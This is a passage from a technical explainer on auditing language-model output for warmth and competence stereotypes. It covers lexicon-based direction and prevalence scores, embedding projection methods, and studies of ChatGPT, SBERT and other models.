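The words came from an older lexicon of about 44,000 words already rated for valence. Mohammad dropped those with near-neutral valence, which left about 26,000. Raters saw one word at a time and judged how strongly people associate it with feeling trustworthy or untrustworthy, on a scale from −3 to 3. In a separate questionnaire, raters did the same for feeling sociable or unsociable. Trust here corresponds to the morality facet. Raters were told to think of a word's main sense and to answer as most English speakers would.

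The average word received about eight ratings for sociability and eleven for trust. To catch careless raters, Mohammad mixed in questions with known answers and discarded all ratings from anyone who got more than a fifth of them wrong. About 69% of the raters lived in the United States and the rest in India, the United Kingdom and Canada, so the scores mainly reflect American associations.

To check reliability, Mohammad split each word's ratings into two random halves, computed scores from each half and correlated the two resulting rankings. Over 1,000 repetitions, the correlation averaged 0.965 for sociability and 0.943 for trust. A new group of similar raters would therefore produce nearly the same list.

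A word's warmth score is its sociability score or its trust score, whichever is further from zero. "Uplifting" scores 3 for sociability and 0.67 for trust, so its warmth is 3. The table shows some other entries.

| Word | Sociability | Trust | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| wedding | 2.88 | 2.22 | 2.88 |
| ethicist | 1.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| epidemiologist | −0.71 | 2.36 | 2.36 |
| grief | 2.00 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
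| bikini | 1.38 | 0.00 | 1.38 |
| appendix | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| impractical | −1.50 | −0.55 | −1.50 |
| bacteria | −2.11 | −0.36 | −2.11 |
| stalker | −3.00 | −2.67 | −3.00 |

The rule has a large effect on words whose two scores differ. An average would give "epidemiologist" a warmth of about 0.8, while the rule gives it 2.36 and hides its slightly unsociable score. The rule also leaves few words neutral for warmth, only 10.5%, compared with about 39% for trust. The lexicon includes the separate scores, so an auditor can use those or average them instead.

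The entries for "bikini" and "bacteria" show that reliable ratings can be irrelevant. Raters agree that bacteria seem unsociable, but a sentence about a nurse who kills bacteria isn't a criticism of the nurse. Nicolas and colleagues avoid some of this problem because their lists contain mostly words that could describe a person. The larger lexicon covers more of the words in a text, but many of the words it scores have nothing to do with anyone's character.

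Mohammad took its competence scores from an existing lexicon of dominance, which concerns power and control. He treats dominance and competence as the same thing, but the stereotype content model doesn't count power and status as competence. A text about a rich but foolish heir could get a high competence score because it has more words about power than about ability.

A second version of the lexicon, which Mohammad (2025) describes in *The NRC Words or Warmth (WoW) Lexicon*, adds about 16,000 expressions of more than one word.

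### Direction and prevalence

After looking up the words, the auditor can turn the counts into a score for direction (high or low) and a score for prevalence, which is how much of a description concerns a dimension at all:

direction = (high words − low words) / all words on the dimension

prevalence = words on the dimension / all descriptive words

Direction runs from −1, when every word on the dimension is low, to +1, when every word is high. Prevalence runs from 0 to 1 and counts high and low words alike, so "honest" and "dishonest" both raise the prevalence of warmth.

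Suppose a program uses 20 descriptive words for a nurse and 20 for a doctor. The nurse gets eight warmth words, such as "caring" and "gentle", and two competence words, such as "skilled". The doctor gets two warmth words and eight competence words. All of these words indicate high warmth or high competence, and the other ten in each description relate to neither.

| | Warmth words | Competence words | Warmth direction | Competence direction | Warmth prevalence | Competence prevalence |
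|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 8 | 2 | +1 | +1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Doctor | 2 | 8 | +1 | +1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

For the nurse, the direction of warmth is (8 − 0) / 8 = 1 and the direction of competence is (2 − 0) / 2 = 1. The doctor's scores are the same, so an audit that measured only direction would find no difference between the program's descriptions of nurses and doctors. The descriptions differ in prevalence, in the same way that Maria's reference differs from David's.

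If a text contains no words on a dimension, its direction on that dimension is undefined, because the formula would divide by zero. Maria's reference praises her as generous and caring but doesn't mention her skill, so it has no competence direction. An auditor should treat this as missing rather than as 0, since 0 would mean that the high and low words balance. Nicolas and colleagues give an example of such a balance, in which someone describes a group as "friendly", "religious" and "liberal". On their scale of beliefs, "religious" counts as high and "liberal" as low, so the direction is 0 even though two of the three words are about beliefs.

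Direction is also unstable when it is based on few words. With two warmth words that each have a clear direction, the only possible scores are −1, 0 and +1, so reversing the direction of one word moves the score by a whole point. Adding up the counts over all the descriptions of a group and computing direction once is usually better than averaging the scores of short texts.

The difficulty in measuring prevalence is deciding which words count as descriptive. Every word counts in a list of single-word answers, but in a paragraph, dividing by the total number of words would give a wordy description a lower prevalence of warmth than a terse one with the same adjectives. The auditor can instead count only adjectives, or only words that appear in at least one of the word lists, as long as the rule is the same for every group.

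Some studies combine the two measures without naming them. To score posts on the social network X that mention a group, Mohammad subtracts the percentage of low words from the percentage of high words. If every word on the dimension is either high or low, this equals direction multiplied by prevalence:

(high − low) / all words = direction × prevalence

A single score cannot distinguish a text that says little about warmth from one that says a lot but makes conflicting judgments. A text of 20 words with two high warmth words and no low ones scores 2 / 20 = 0.10. A text of the same length with six high words and four low ones also scores 0.10, though half of its words are about warmth. Zero is also not a neutral point on this scale. Across 3.1 million posts from the United States and Canada, the average was 0.50 for warmth and 0.14 for competence, so a group with a warmth score of 0.30 would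 be well below average.

The combined score does pick up familiar stereotypes. In these posts, terms for women tended to appear alongside warmer words, and terms for men alongside words with higher competence scores. One exception was "grandfather", which scored higher on warmth than the female terms. Posts mentioning Muslims, Jews or immigrants had low warmth scores. For "homosexual", the trust score was much lower than the sociability score, a difference that a single warmth score would obscure.

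### The two measures in ChatGPT and SBERT

The nurse and doctor examples are invented. In real output, groups with a higher direction might also have a higher prevalence, and an audit would then lose little by measuring only one of them. Nicolas and Caliskan tested whether direction and prevalence go together in *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*. They had GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, list characteristics for the same social group terms as in their taxonomy study. They also used SBERT, which turns text into embeddings and doesn't write anything. For each term, they removed near-synonyms and took the 50 words, out of about 27,000, whose SBERT embeddings were closest to the term's. They scored both sets of words with the dictionaries.

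For warmth, direction explained 5.1% of the variation in prevalence in ChatGPT and 3.8% in SBERT. For competence, it explained 6.3% and 3.3%. The calculation allowed for the possibility that prevalence is highest for groups with very high or very low direction scores. Knowing whether a group's words were warm or cold therefore gave very little information about how many of them concerned warmth.

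ChatGPT sometimes described two groups in about equally favourable words but used many more of those words for one group. Its competence words for engineers and musicians differed by only 0.07 standard deviations in direction (how favourable they were) but by 1.36 in prevalence (how many there were), with engineers getting more. For warmth, Christians and Hindus differed by 0.08 in direction and 3.38 in prevalence.

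The comparison between women and men is less convincing. Warmth was more prevalent in the words for women by 1.40 standard deviations, a statistically significant difference. The difference in direction was also large, at 1.00 standard deviations, but it narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for significance (P = 0.056), and the paper describes the two groups as similar in direction. Men and women most likely differed on both measures. The paper itself warns against drawing conclusions from one result being significant and another not.

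The researchers repeated the test with surnames common among Asian, Hispanic and White Americans. A surname is closer than a label such as "Hispanic people" to the text an employer's program would process in an application.

| Program | Surnames | Warmth direction | Warmth prevalence | Competence direction | Competence prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Asian | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
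| ChatGPT | Hispanic | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| ChatGPT | White | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| SBERT | Asian | −0.30 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| SBERT | Hispanic | −0.49 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| SBERT | White | −0.54 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

In ChatGPT's output, the competence words for Hispanic and White surnames were almost equally favourable (0.93 and 0.88), but they made up 31% of the words for Hispanic surnames and 43% of those for White ones. An audit that measured only direction, meaning how favourable the words were, would have missed this difference.

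SBERT also showed a significant difference in prevalence but not in direction, though its numbers are harder to interpret. A prevalence of 0.03 means only one or two competence words per Hispanic surname. The directions, 0.44 and 0.06, look far apart, and the difference may have failed to reach significance only because it was based on so few words.

Direction and prevalence also overlapped more for surnames than for group terms. In ChatGPT, direction explained 36.6% of the variation in the prevalence of warmth and 26.5% of that in the prevalence of competence. In SBERT, it explained 4.5% and 12.1%. How much an auditor would miss by leaving out prevalence therefore depends on the model and how the prompts identify a group.

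Prevalence also affects how well direction predicts overall attitudes. ChatGPT also rated how positively American society views each group. Direction on warmth and competence explained 14.1% of the variation in these ratings. Adding prevalence raised this to 20.3%, and allowing the effect of direction to depend on prevalence raised it to 31.6%. Whether the competence words were high or low made a clear difference to a group's rating when competence was a common topic for that group, but no detectable difference when it was a rare one. ChatGPT's word lists also predicted how 1,790 Americans thought society viewed the groups, with the same three steps explaining 17.1%, 22.7% and 32.2% of the variation.

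People show a similar pattern when they rate groups themselves. In the surveys by Nicolas and colleagues, competence ratings predicted the overall view of a group with a weight of 0.18 when none of a person's three free answers concerned competence, and 0.32 when all three did. For warmth, the weights were 0.34 and 0.43.

GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so its figures for particular groups are weak evidence about current models. Auditors have to measure direction and prevalence again for each new model.

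### Telling warmth apart from valence

Warm words are mostly pleasant and cold words mostly unpleasant, so a warmth score may be little more than a score of valence, or how positive the text is. The same applies to competence. If both scores mainly reflect valence, measuring two dimensions adds little to an ordinary test of how positively a program writes about each group.

Nicolas and colleagues found a correlation above 0.73 between direction and valence for ability, sociability and morality. A correlation of 0.73 means that the two measures share about half their variation. The true overlap may be larger, because they took valence from general-purpose word lists, often developed for texts such as product reviews, and noise in those scores would lower the correlation. The correlation was weaker for assertiveness and close to zero for beliefs.

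Some overlap between warmth and pleasantness is expected, since good intentions are a large part of what makes a person likeable. It becomes a problem when a word gets a high warmth score merely for being pleasant. Mohammad's lexicon appears to contain such cases. "Luckiest" scores 2.57 for warmth and "sumptuously" 2.14, though neither has anything to do with kindness or honesty. "Impractical" scores −1.50, although it criticizes someone's competence. Leaving out words of neutral valence probably makes the problem worse, because it removes words that might signal coldness without being unpleasant. But "grief" is an unpleasant word and scores 2.00, so the raters were not simply recording what they liked.

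An auditor can test a warmth score with sentences that praise warmth, criticize warmth, praise competence and criticize competence. The score should differ sharply between "She is kind" and "She is cruel", and hardly at all between "She is brilliant" and "She is hopeless at her job". If "She is brilliant" scores much warmer than "She is hopeless at her job", the measure is responding to valence. The same sentences can test a competence score, which should differ sharply between the second pair and hardly at all between the first.

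As a second check, the auditor can score each description for valence with a separate lexicon and have people rate a sample of the descriptions for warmth. A regression can then show whether the warmth score still helps predict the human ratings after controlling for valence. If it doesn't, the auditor should report the score as a measure of valence.

If a program writes more favourably about one group, that group will tend to score higher on both warmth and competence. Valence alone therefore cannot easily explain a result in which women score higher than men on warmth but lower on competence. When one group scores higher on both, the difference may reflect only valence, so the auditor should repeat the comparison among descriptions of similar valence before calling it a difference in warmth.

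This problem affects prevalence less, because prevalence counts high and low words alike. But the dictionary for morality has almost four low words for every high one, so a hostile text has more chances of a match than a friendly one. Nicolas and Caliskan found that groups with a higher prevalence of warmth were viewed less favourably, after allowing for direction. They suggest that stereotypes about warmth are more negative than others, which fits the human data. The imbalance in the word list could also contribute to the result.

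### What word counts get wrong

The invented sentences in the table show five common errors. The middle column assumes a lexicon that contains the obvious words, such as "kind" and "cruel", with their usual scores.

| Sentence | What the count finds | What a reader understands |
|---|---|---|
| Anna is not kind, honest or fair. | Three warm words | Anna is cold |
| Ben is so generous that he once lent me my own pen. | One warm word | Ben is mean with his things |
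| Carla wears a warm coat in her cold office. | One warm word and one cold word | Nothing about Carla's character |
| Omar calmed a cruel and stupid customer. | One cold word and one incompetent word | Omar is patient and capable |
| Ella would give you the shirt off her back. | Nothing | Ella is generous |

Errors from negation are the easiest of these to reduce. A program can reverse the score of a word that follows "not" or "never", though this rule fails on "not only kind but clever". Negation affects direction more than prevalence, since "not kind" is still a remark about warmth.

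Sarcasm and insinuation are harder to score by counting words, because the words themselves may be harmless. Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum (2026), in *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text*, give the example of a post whose writer asks everyone who believes in a god to leave, then adds, "The meeting will now continue for the grown ups only." Based on this post, human raters gave religious people the lowest possible scores for sociability and competence, although it contains no insult that a lexicon could match.

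Words with several senses cause errors mainly in specialised text. Nicolas and colleagues point out that their morality list includes "setup", in the sense of a plot to incriminate someone, so a text about computer equipment could score as very dishonest. Job titles and workplaces can cause similar errors in an audit. If a lexicon lists "patient" as a warm word, every description of a nurse who "sees a patient" will raise the warmth score for nurses relative to accountants. Looking up only adjectives would remove most of these cases.

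Words about someone else can reverse a comparison. When Mohammad looked up the words themselves, "doctor" had a high competence score, but in posts on X, the words around "doctor" had a lower competence score than those around "nurse". Mohammad attributes this to people often mentioning doctors when they are ill or cannot get an appointment, so the words convey the writer's lack of control. Generated stories have the same problem whenever the person of interest meets someone else. A program that analyzes the grammar of each sentence can restrict the count to words about the right person, but it will also make mistakes.

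A group's name can also distort the count. Words of Warmth gives "disabled" a very low competence score, which reflects how the raters think people see the group. If the label stays in the text, the auditor adds that stereotype to every description of a disabled person, however the program described them. Auditors should therefore remove group labels before counting.

Words missing from the lexicon lower the measured prevalence of a dimension and can bias its measured direction. Lexicons capture single adjectives better than idioms or behaviour, and a story may show that someone is generous without using any word for generosity. Multi-word entries help with set phrases, but no list can include every kind act. The auditor should report the share of words matched for each group, because a program that praises one group with adjectives and another with anecdotes would seem to praise the first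 group more.

If an error is equally common in descriptions of every group, it mostly adds noise and makes real differences harder to detect. Errors that are more common for one group can create a false difference between groups, and collecting more text doesn't remove them. The word "patient" would be as frequent in a million descriptions of nurses as in a thousand. Mohammad advises against drawing conclusions about single sentences from word scores and recommends comparing large amounts of text. An auditor who follows that advice still needs to read a sample from each group, with the matched words highlighted, and count how many of those words describe the person.

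## Placing words and sentences on the two axes

A word count can only score the words in its lexicon, but words outside the lexicon still have embeddings. If "bighearted" isn't in the lexicon but its embedding is near those of "kind" and "generous", a program can still give it a high warmth score. To do this, researchers draw one line through the embeddings from cold to warm and another from incompetent to competent, and use projection to calculate how far along each line a word lies. Fraser, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2021), in *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes*, were the first, as far as they knew, to apply this method to the stereotype content model.

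### From seed words to axes

The researchers started with the seed words that Nicolas and colleagues had collected from psychological questionnaires: 74 warm, 81 cold, 68 competent and 60 incompetent. In the version that worked best, each word had an embedding of 300 numbers. The method then has three steps:

1. Average the embeddings at each pole. The 74 warm words give one list of 300 numbers that stands for "warm", and the other three sets give lists for "cold", "competent" and "incompetent".
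2. Subtract opposite poles. "Warm" minus "cold" is the warmth direction *w*, and "competent" minus "incompetent" is the competence direction *c*. The subtraction cancels whatever the two poles have in common, such as the fact that both consist of words for describing people.
3. Express any other word *x* as a mixture of the two directions:

x ≈ a × w + b × c

Here *a* is the word's warmth score and *b* is its competence score. The program picks the values of *a* and *b* that bring the mixture as close as possible to the word's embedding. The match is almost never exact, because the embedding contains much besides warmth and competence. On this scale, the average warm seed word and the average cold one differ by exactly 1 in warmth and 0 in competence.

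The published formula for the third step multiplies the word's embedding by the inverse of a matrix whose columns are the two directions. This matrix has no inverse, because it has 300 rows and two columns and only square matrices have inverses. The formula comes from *The POLAR Framework* (Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues, 2020), which describes words by their positions between opposites such as hot and cold. That paper specifies the Moore–Penrose generalized inverse, or pseudo-inverse, which exists for any matrix. If M is the matrix and Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped, the pseudo-inverse is (MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀ, and multiplying it by *x* gives the weights for the closest mixture.

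### Separate scores or joint scores

A simpler way to get two scores is to take the dot product of the word with each direction separately. The dot product is the sum of products in the formula for cosine similarity. If a direction has length 1, the dot product measures how far the word extends along it. The two methods give the same scores when the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, but otherwise they can differ a lot.

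Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers, that the warmth direction was (1, 0) and the competence direction (−0.6, 0.8), and that a word lay at (0.5, 0.5). The separate dot products are:

- warmth: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5
- competence: 0.5 × (−0.6) + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1

Solving for both scores together means finding the *a* and *b* for which a × (1, 0) + b × (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.5, 0.5). The second number in each pair gives 0.8b = 0.5, so b = 0.625. The first gives a − 0.6 × 0.625 = 0.5, so a = 0.875. The word therefore scores 0.875 and 0.625 by this method, compared with 0.5 and 0.1 when each score is calculated separately.

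The scores differ because the warmth and competence directions point partly away from each other. Their dot product is −0.6, so when a program scores them separately, any warmth in a word lowers its competence score. A word at (1, 0), which is pure warmth, gets a competence score of −0.6. Solving for both together removes this overlap and gives that word a warmth of 1 and a competence of 0.

The choice can change the result of an audit. Suppose a model's descriptions of women average (0.5, 0.5) and its descriptions of men average (0, 0.4).

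| | Warmth, separate | Competence, separate | Warmth, joint | Competence, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.875 | 0.625 |
| Men | 0 | 0.32 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

With separate scores, the auditor would report the familiar stereotype of warm women and competent men, but with joint scores, women score higher on both dimensions for the same descriptions.

For directions of length 1, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Stereotype Content Analysis on Color-related Social Bias*, give a formula that turns separate scores into joint ones. If *d* is the dot product of the two directions, then:

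joint warmth = (separate warmth − d × separate competence) / (1 − d²)

Swapping warmth and competence in the formula gives the other score. Joint scores become unreliable as the directions get closer to parallel, because d² approaches 1 and the program divides by a number close to zero. At d = 0.95 the divisor is about 0.1, so small errors in the embeddings become about ten times as large. Choi and colleagues used the formula to score eight models' descriptions of people in pictures. They built each direction from favourable words alone, without subtracting an opposite pole. Words for warmth and words for competence are both compliments, so the two directions probably lie fairly close together.

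Separate scores may match human ratings better than joint scores, because the overlap between the two axes could reflect how people think. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, compared embeddings from Google's Gemma 3 models with Americans' ratings of 301 words on 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise. They scored each scale separately, and the scores correlated with the human ratings at between 0.3 and 0.7. "Whitening", which transforms the whole embedding space to make its main directions independent of one another, lowered the average correlation by about 20%. Whitening is a more drastic step than solving for two scores together, so this result suggests, but doesn't establish, that separate scores are the safer choice for predicting how people would rate a text on each scale. Joint scores are suited to testing whether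 two groups differ in competence by more than their difference in warmth would predict. An auditor can calculate both and report the angle between the axes.

Published descriptions don't always make clear which method the researchers used. In the main text of their 2024 comparison of data sources, Fraser and colleagues describe each score as a projection onto one dimension, which suggests separate dot products. But their appendix gives the inverse formula, which produces joint scores. The dimensions were only weakly correlated (0.13 on average), so the choice of method probably made little difference in that study.

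### Tests on single words and on groups

To test the 2021 axes, Fraser and colleagues used 3,159 words from the longer lists that Nicolas and colleagues had generated from the seed words. Each word was labeled high or low for either warmth or competence, and its placement counted as correct if the sign of its score matched the label. The best embeddings, from a program called FastText, placed 85.0% of the warmth words and 85.8% of the competence words correctly. Other embeddings did worse. Those from word2vec, an older program, placed 72.6% of the competence words correctly, and a GloVe set built from Twitter posts placed 72.8% of the warmth words correctly.

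These percentages are less impressive than they look. About 70% of the warmth words on the longer lists are cold, so a program that called every word cold would be right about 70% of the time. The test words are also mostly synonyms and antonyms of the seed words, so they are easier to place than the words in an ordinary text.

The researchers also checked whether groups fell in the same places on the axes as in psychological surveys. They took the descriptions from StereoSet, a collection of stereotypes that paid online workers wrote about groups. For each group, they averaged the embeddings of the workers' words and projected the average onto the axes. Surveys had covered 24 of the groups or similar ones, and 67% of these landed in the quadrant predicted by the surveys, such as warm but incompetent. Placing groups at random would get about a quarter right.

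Some of the misses have plausible explanations. In surveys, people see men as competent but cold, but "gentlemen" came out warm because workers had described them as polite and considerate. People see children as warm but incompetent, but workers called schoolboys "naughty", which made them colder than schoolgirls. Arabs came out cold and competent instead of cold and incompetent, perhaps because "dangerous" and "violent" imply an ability to carry out one's aims. The researchers find these results reasonable, but they explained the misses after seeing them and did not examine the successes in the same way.

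At least one success may depend partly on how the words were filtered. Before averaging, the researchers discarded words that were far from the rest of a group's words, to remove idiosyncratic answers. For grandfathers, this removed "smart" and all four occurrences of "wise", and left words such as "old", "feeble" and "antiquated". The remaining words placed the group among the warm but incompetent, as predicted. Averaging can also hide a split in opinion. For example, some workers described policemen as corrupt and racist, and others described them as strong and heroic.

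### From words to sentences

Averaging word embeddings doesn't handle negation, since "kind" has the same embedding in "not kind" as it does alone. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2022), in *Computational Modeling of Stereotype Content in Text*, therefore switched to sentence embeddings. They put each seed adjective into the template "These people are always ___" and built the axes from the resulting embeddings. They could then project any other sentence onto the axes in the same way.

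Each of the original training sentences had a label for only one dimension. "These people are always friendly" is warm, but its competence is undefined. In practice, the warmth and competence sentences were negatively correlated, as in the worked example. The researchers tried to fix this with training sentences containing two adjectives, one for each dimension. "Smart and friendly" is high on both, "stupid and cruel" is low on both, and the other two combinations are mixed.

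With these sentences, subtracting opposite poles gives two diagonal directions. One runs from cold and incompetent to warm and competent, and the other from warm but incompetent to cold but competent. The program projects a sentence onto the diagonals and then rotates the result by 45 degrees, so that warmth and competence become the axes again. If *p* and *q* are the positions on the two diagonals, the rotation gives:

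warmth = (p − q) / √2

competence = (p + q) / √2

If the embedding of a two-adjective sentence were the sum of a warmth part and a competence part, the diagonals would be *w* + *c* and *c* − *w*, which are at right angles whenever *w* and *c* have the same length. The final scores would then be the same as the joint scores from one-adjective sentences, apart from the constant √2. In the worked example, *p* is 0.75 and *q* is −0.125, so *p* − *q* is 0.875 and *p* + *q* is 0.625, as before. Any improvement must therefore arise because real sentence embeddings are not exact sums of this kind.

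With the best embeddings, the program put 81.6% of two-adjective sentences in the correct quadrant, up from 73.9%. The test sentences now had the same form as the training sentences, which may have helped. The researchers improved the results a little more by first compressing each embedding from 1,024 numbers to 10 with partial least squares, a technique that keeps the information most useful for predicting the labels.

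They tested 30 combinations of embeddings and settings, each time training on 80% of the seed words and testing on the rest. The table compares the combination they chose, which used embeddings from the RoBERTa model, with one that had the same settings but averaged GloVe word embeddings. The program had to get one dimension right in the first two tests and both in the last two.

| Test | Example | RoBERTa | Averaged words |
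|---|---|---|---|
| One adjective | These people are always friendly | 97.9% | 92.3% |
| Negation | These people are never friendly | 95.8% | 7.7% |
| Two adjectives | These people are always friendly and smart | 84.4% | 65.3% |
| Varied wording | This group is known for being friendly as well as smart | 78.7% | 61.4% |

The averaged word embeddings were right 92.3% of the time with "always" and 7.7% with "never". These figures add up to 100%, as would be expected if changing "always" to "never" did not change the answers. RoBERTa was almost as accurate on negated sentences as on plain statements, but accuracy fell as the wording became more complex. All of these sentences are much simpler than those in a typical reference or story.

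The researchers also tested whether the scores reflect human judgments of how warm or competent a word is, since "caring" is warmer than "sentimental" even though both count as warm. The three authors rated 235 seed adjectives for warmth and competence, and the program's scores for sentences containing those adjectives correlated with the ratings at 0.87 for warmth and 0.86 for competence. The authors' ratings correlated with one another at 0.83 to 0.92, so the program's scores matched their ratings about as closely as their ratings matched each other. This is strong evidence that the scores capture degree for adjectives in a fixed template, although the three raters built the method and are not a typical sample of readers.

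Finally, they returned to StereoSet and projected the workers' full sentences. The sentence method put 82% of 22 groups in the quadrant that surveys predicted, compared with 45% for counting words from the long lists. More than 60% of the sentences contained no competence word from the lists, and 60% contained no warmth word. Some of the matches were misleading. One sentence described people as "poorly educated", and "educated" was counted as a sign of competence. In another, a man "looks like an evil scientist", and "like" raised his warmth score.

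The 82% is not directly comparable with the 67% from the 2021 test, because the list of groups and some of the predictions changed. For example, researchers were predicted to be warm and competent in 2021, based on a survey about professors, but cold and competent in 2022, based on newer surveys. Since the correct answer for a group can depend on the survey used, a difference of a few percentage points means little.

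### Scores for sentences about something else

Unlike a word count, a projection gives every sentence a score. The 2022 paper describes this as an advantage, but it means that even sentences unrelated to warmth or competence get scores on both.

When Fraser and colleagues applied the sentence method to Twitter posts, many posts about older people fell in the low-warmth, low-competence quadrant. Typical words in these posts included "die", "COVID" and "vulnerable". Many of the writers were apparently reporting that older people were dying in the pandemic, not criticizing their character. Posts about the high death rate of Black women in childbirth fell in the same quadrant, although many were sympathetic.

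Posts that called women beautiful or hot got some of the highest competence scores. The authors suspect a bias in the embeddings, but add that people also tend to assume attractive people are more capable. Kozlowski and colleagues demonstrated a similar spillover in Gemma 3. For example, when they shifted the embedding of "winter" towards "beautiful", the model became more likely to associate winter with "kind" than with "cruel". Across their 28 scales, the spillover from one scale to another grew with the overlap between the two scales' directions.

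An auditor can reduce these errors by first removing sentences that don't describe the person, or by treating scores near zero as irrelevant. In the 2024 study, Fraser and colleagues counted a text as relevant to a dimension only if its score was at least 0.5 or at most −0.5. This threshold roughly separated words about a dimension from other words in their validation data. The share of texts that pass the threshold measures prevalence. However, the threshold wouldn't remove posts about beauty if their competence scores are high enough.

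### Ten occupations in four kinds of text

The 2024 study tested how well projection reproduces survey ratings when the text comes from different sources. It covered ten occupations: politicians, teachers, CEOs, scientists, bankers, accountants, engineers, farmers, lawyers and nurses. The researchers built six axes, one for each of the four facets, one for status and one for beliefs. They defined each pole with only two adjectives, such as "friendly" and "sociable" for high sociability, to match the rating scales in the survey. On separate word lists, the axes gave the correct direction 95% of the time.

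The survey ratings came from the 400 Americans who had described groups freely for Nicolas and colleagues. The researchers compared them with four kinds of text:

- Adjectives: the words that the same Americans had written before they filled in the scales.
- StereoSet: about 55 sentences per occupation by paid online workers, who had to write down stereotypes.
- ChatGPT: about 81 sentences per occupation from the 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which they asked for adjectives, stereotypes and beliefs that are common in North America.
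- Twitter: posts from the United States and Canada in which the occupation's name came before "are" and an adjective. This filter cut the average from about 119,000 posts per occupation to 2,830.

For each source, they averaged the scores of all the texts about each occupation, ranked the ten occupations on each dimension, and correlated each ranking with the corresponding one from the survey.

Morality and status gave the most consistent results, with correlations above 0.5 in every source. Sociability varied widely by source, with correlations of 0.56 for ChatGPT and 0.43 for StereoSet but a negative correlation for Twitter, where occupations the survey rated as more sociable tended to score lower. Many of the posts about nurses dated from the pandemic and described them as frustrated and tired, which the projection scored as unsociable. Some posts that seemed to praise accountants as fun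 were probably sarcastic.

Assertiveness was hard to predict even from the adjectives, with a correlation of 0.53, although the same people had written the adjectives and given the ratings. Farmers had the lowest assertiveness rating in the survey but the second-highest score from the adjectives. People had apparently taken "assertive" on the scale to mean pushy, while words like "hard-working" and "strong" raised farmers' score in the projection. On Twitter, people often mocked supposedly assertive groups as weak, for instance by calling politicians "spineless". Correlations for beliefs were only moderate in all the text sources, where few texts mentioned beliefs.

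With ten occupations, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The correlations of 0.43, 0.53 and 0.56 could therefore be due to chance, and the differences between them are even less certain. The contrast on sociability between Twitter and the other sources has a better explanation, but it is also based on ten occupations.

The six scores also missed some well-known stereotypes. The researchers found these by grouping similar texts into topics and looking for topics that didn't correspond to any of an occupation's strong scores. The missed stereotypes included the beliefs that nurses are always women and that they are sexy, that scientists are male and lonely, and that engineers are nerds. Bankers' scores described them only as rich and fairly competent, but the researchers also found texts about expensive suits and, in StereoSet and on Twitter,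 the antisemitic claim that bankers are Jewish. They point out that many of the missed stereotypes are arguably more harmful than the ones the scores captured.

Similar scores can also hide different stereotypes. Scientists, CEOs and nurses all scored high in ability in the survey, but the texts described scientists as intelligent and analytical, CEOs as cunning, and nurses as supportive. Grouping the texts by topic and reading a few from each group reveals these differences.

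### Removing names and group labels

Group labels can distort a projection just as they distort a word count. If the embedding model associates nurses with warmth, "Nurses are smart" will get a higher warmth score than "Scientists are smart".

All three studies by Fraser and her co-authors guard against this. In 2021 they left out the group's name and discarded words that refer to a demographic group. Some workers had described prisoners as "black", for example, and a racial bias in the embeddings could have changed the score for prisoners. In 2022 they removed or masked the group's name in each sentence, and in 2024 they replaced it with "these people", which made the sentences about nurses and scientists identical.

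References for individuals need more masking than this, because first names and pronouns also reveal a person's gender. Maria's reference would become "This person is a generous, caring colleague who always makes time for others". To test the masking, an auditor can swap the names and pronouns in a set of descriptions, mask both versions and score them again. Any remaining difference in score comes from a clue that the masking missed, such as "actress" or "grandmother".

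Schuster, Dinisor and colleagues (2024), in *Profiling Bias in LLMs*, show how much a name alone can contribute. They projected 100 popular American women's names and 100 men's names onto warmth and competence in the embeddings of twelve models, ranging from BERT and GPT-2 to several versions of Llama 3. Because a word's embedding in these models depends on the sentence around it, they averaged each seed word's embedding over up to five sentences that gave no hint of gender. They put the names into neutral sentences such as "This is Mary".

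Women's names scored significantly higher on warmth in all twelve models, and men's names scored significantly higher on competence in ten. The exceptions were GPT-Neo, where women's names scored higher on both, and OLMo, where the difference in competence was not significant. Of the narrower facets, morality showed the most consistent difference, with women's names scoring higher in eleven models. Men's names scored higher on assertiveness in only seven.

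The results were weaker for nine pairs of words such as "woman" and "man" or "aunt" and "uncle". Only the four Llama models showed a significant difference in warmth, and no model showed a significant difference in competence. With only nine pairs, the test can detect only large differences. In the newer models, words for transgender and nonbinary people scored lower on warmth than the averages for the female and male words, but the researchers projected only five of these words and could not test the difference statistically.

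The axes were less accurate in some models than in others. On words from the longer lists, the share with the correct sign ranged from 66% to 83% for warmth and from 33% to 84% for competence. GPT-Neo's 33% on competence was worse than chance, but its accuracy rose to 71% when the researchers used the average score as the dividing line instead of zero. Subtracting one pole from the other gives an axis a direction and a unit, but it doesn't guarantee that zero is the neutral point. If all of a model's embeddings lean towards one pole, most words will get the same sign. An auditor should therefore compare groups with each other and avoid calling a group "cold" just because its score is below zero.

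The example sentences also affected accuracy. GPT-2 did much worse when the seed words came in sentences from Reddit, and BERT did much worse when they came without a sentence. In some models, the gender difference reversed direction in the first or last layer. A result from one layer and one set of sentences may therefore not hold for the model as a whole.

### Axes inside a model that writes

Schuster and colleagues measured associations in embeddings and did not examine what the models write. Later studies have looked for warmth and competence in the internal numbers a model computes while processing a request, and some have tested whether these numbers affect its answers.

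Any two sets of seed words will produce two axes, so warmth and competence may be categories that researchers impose on a model rather than ones that matter inside it. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) compares the internal directions that drive a model's trait-related behaviour with people's impressions of personality. The model's two main axes matched warmth and competence.

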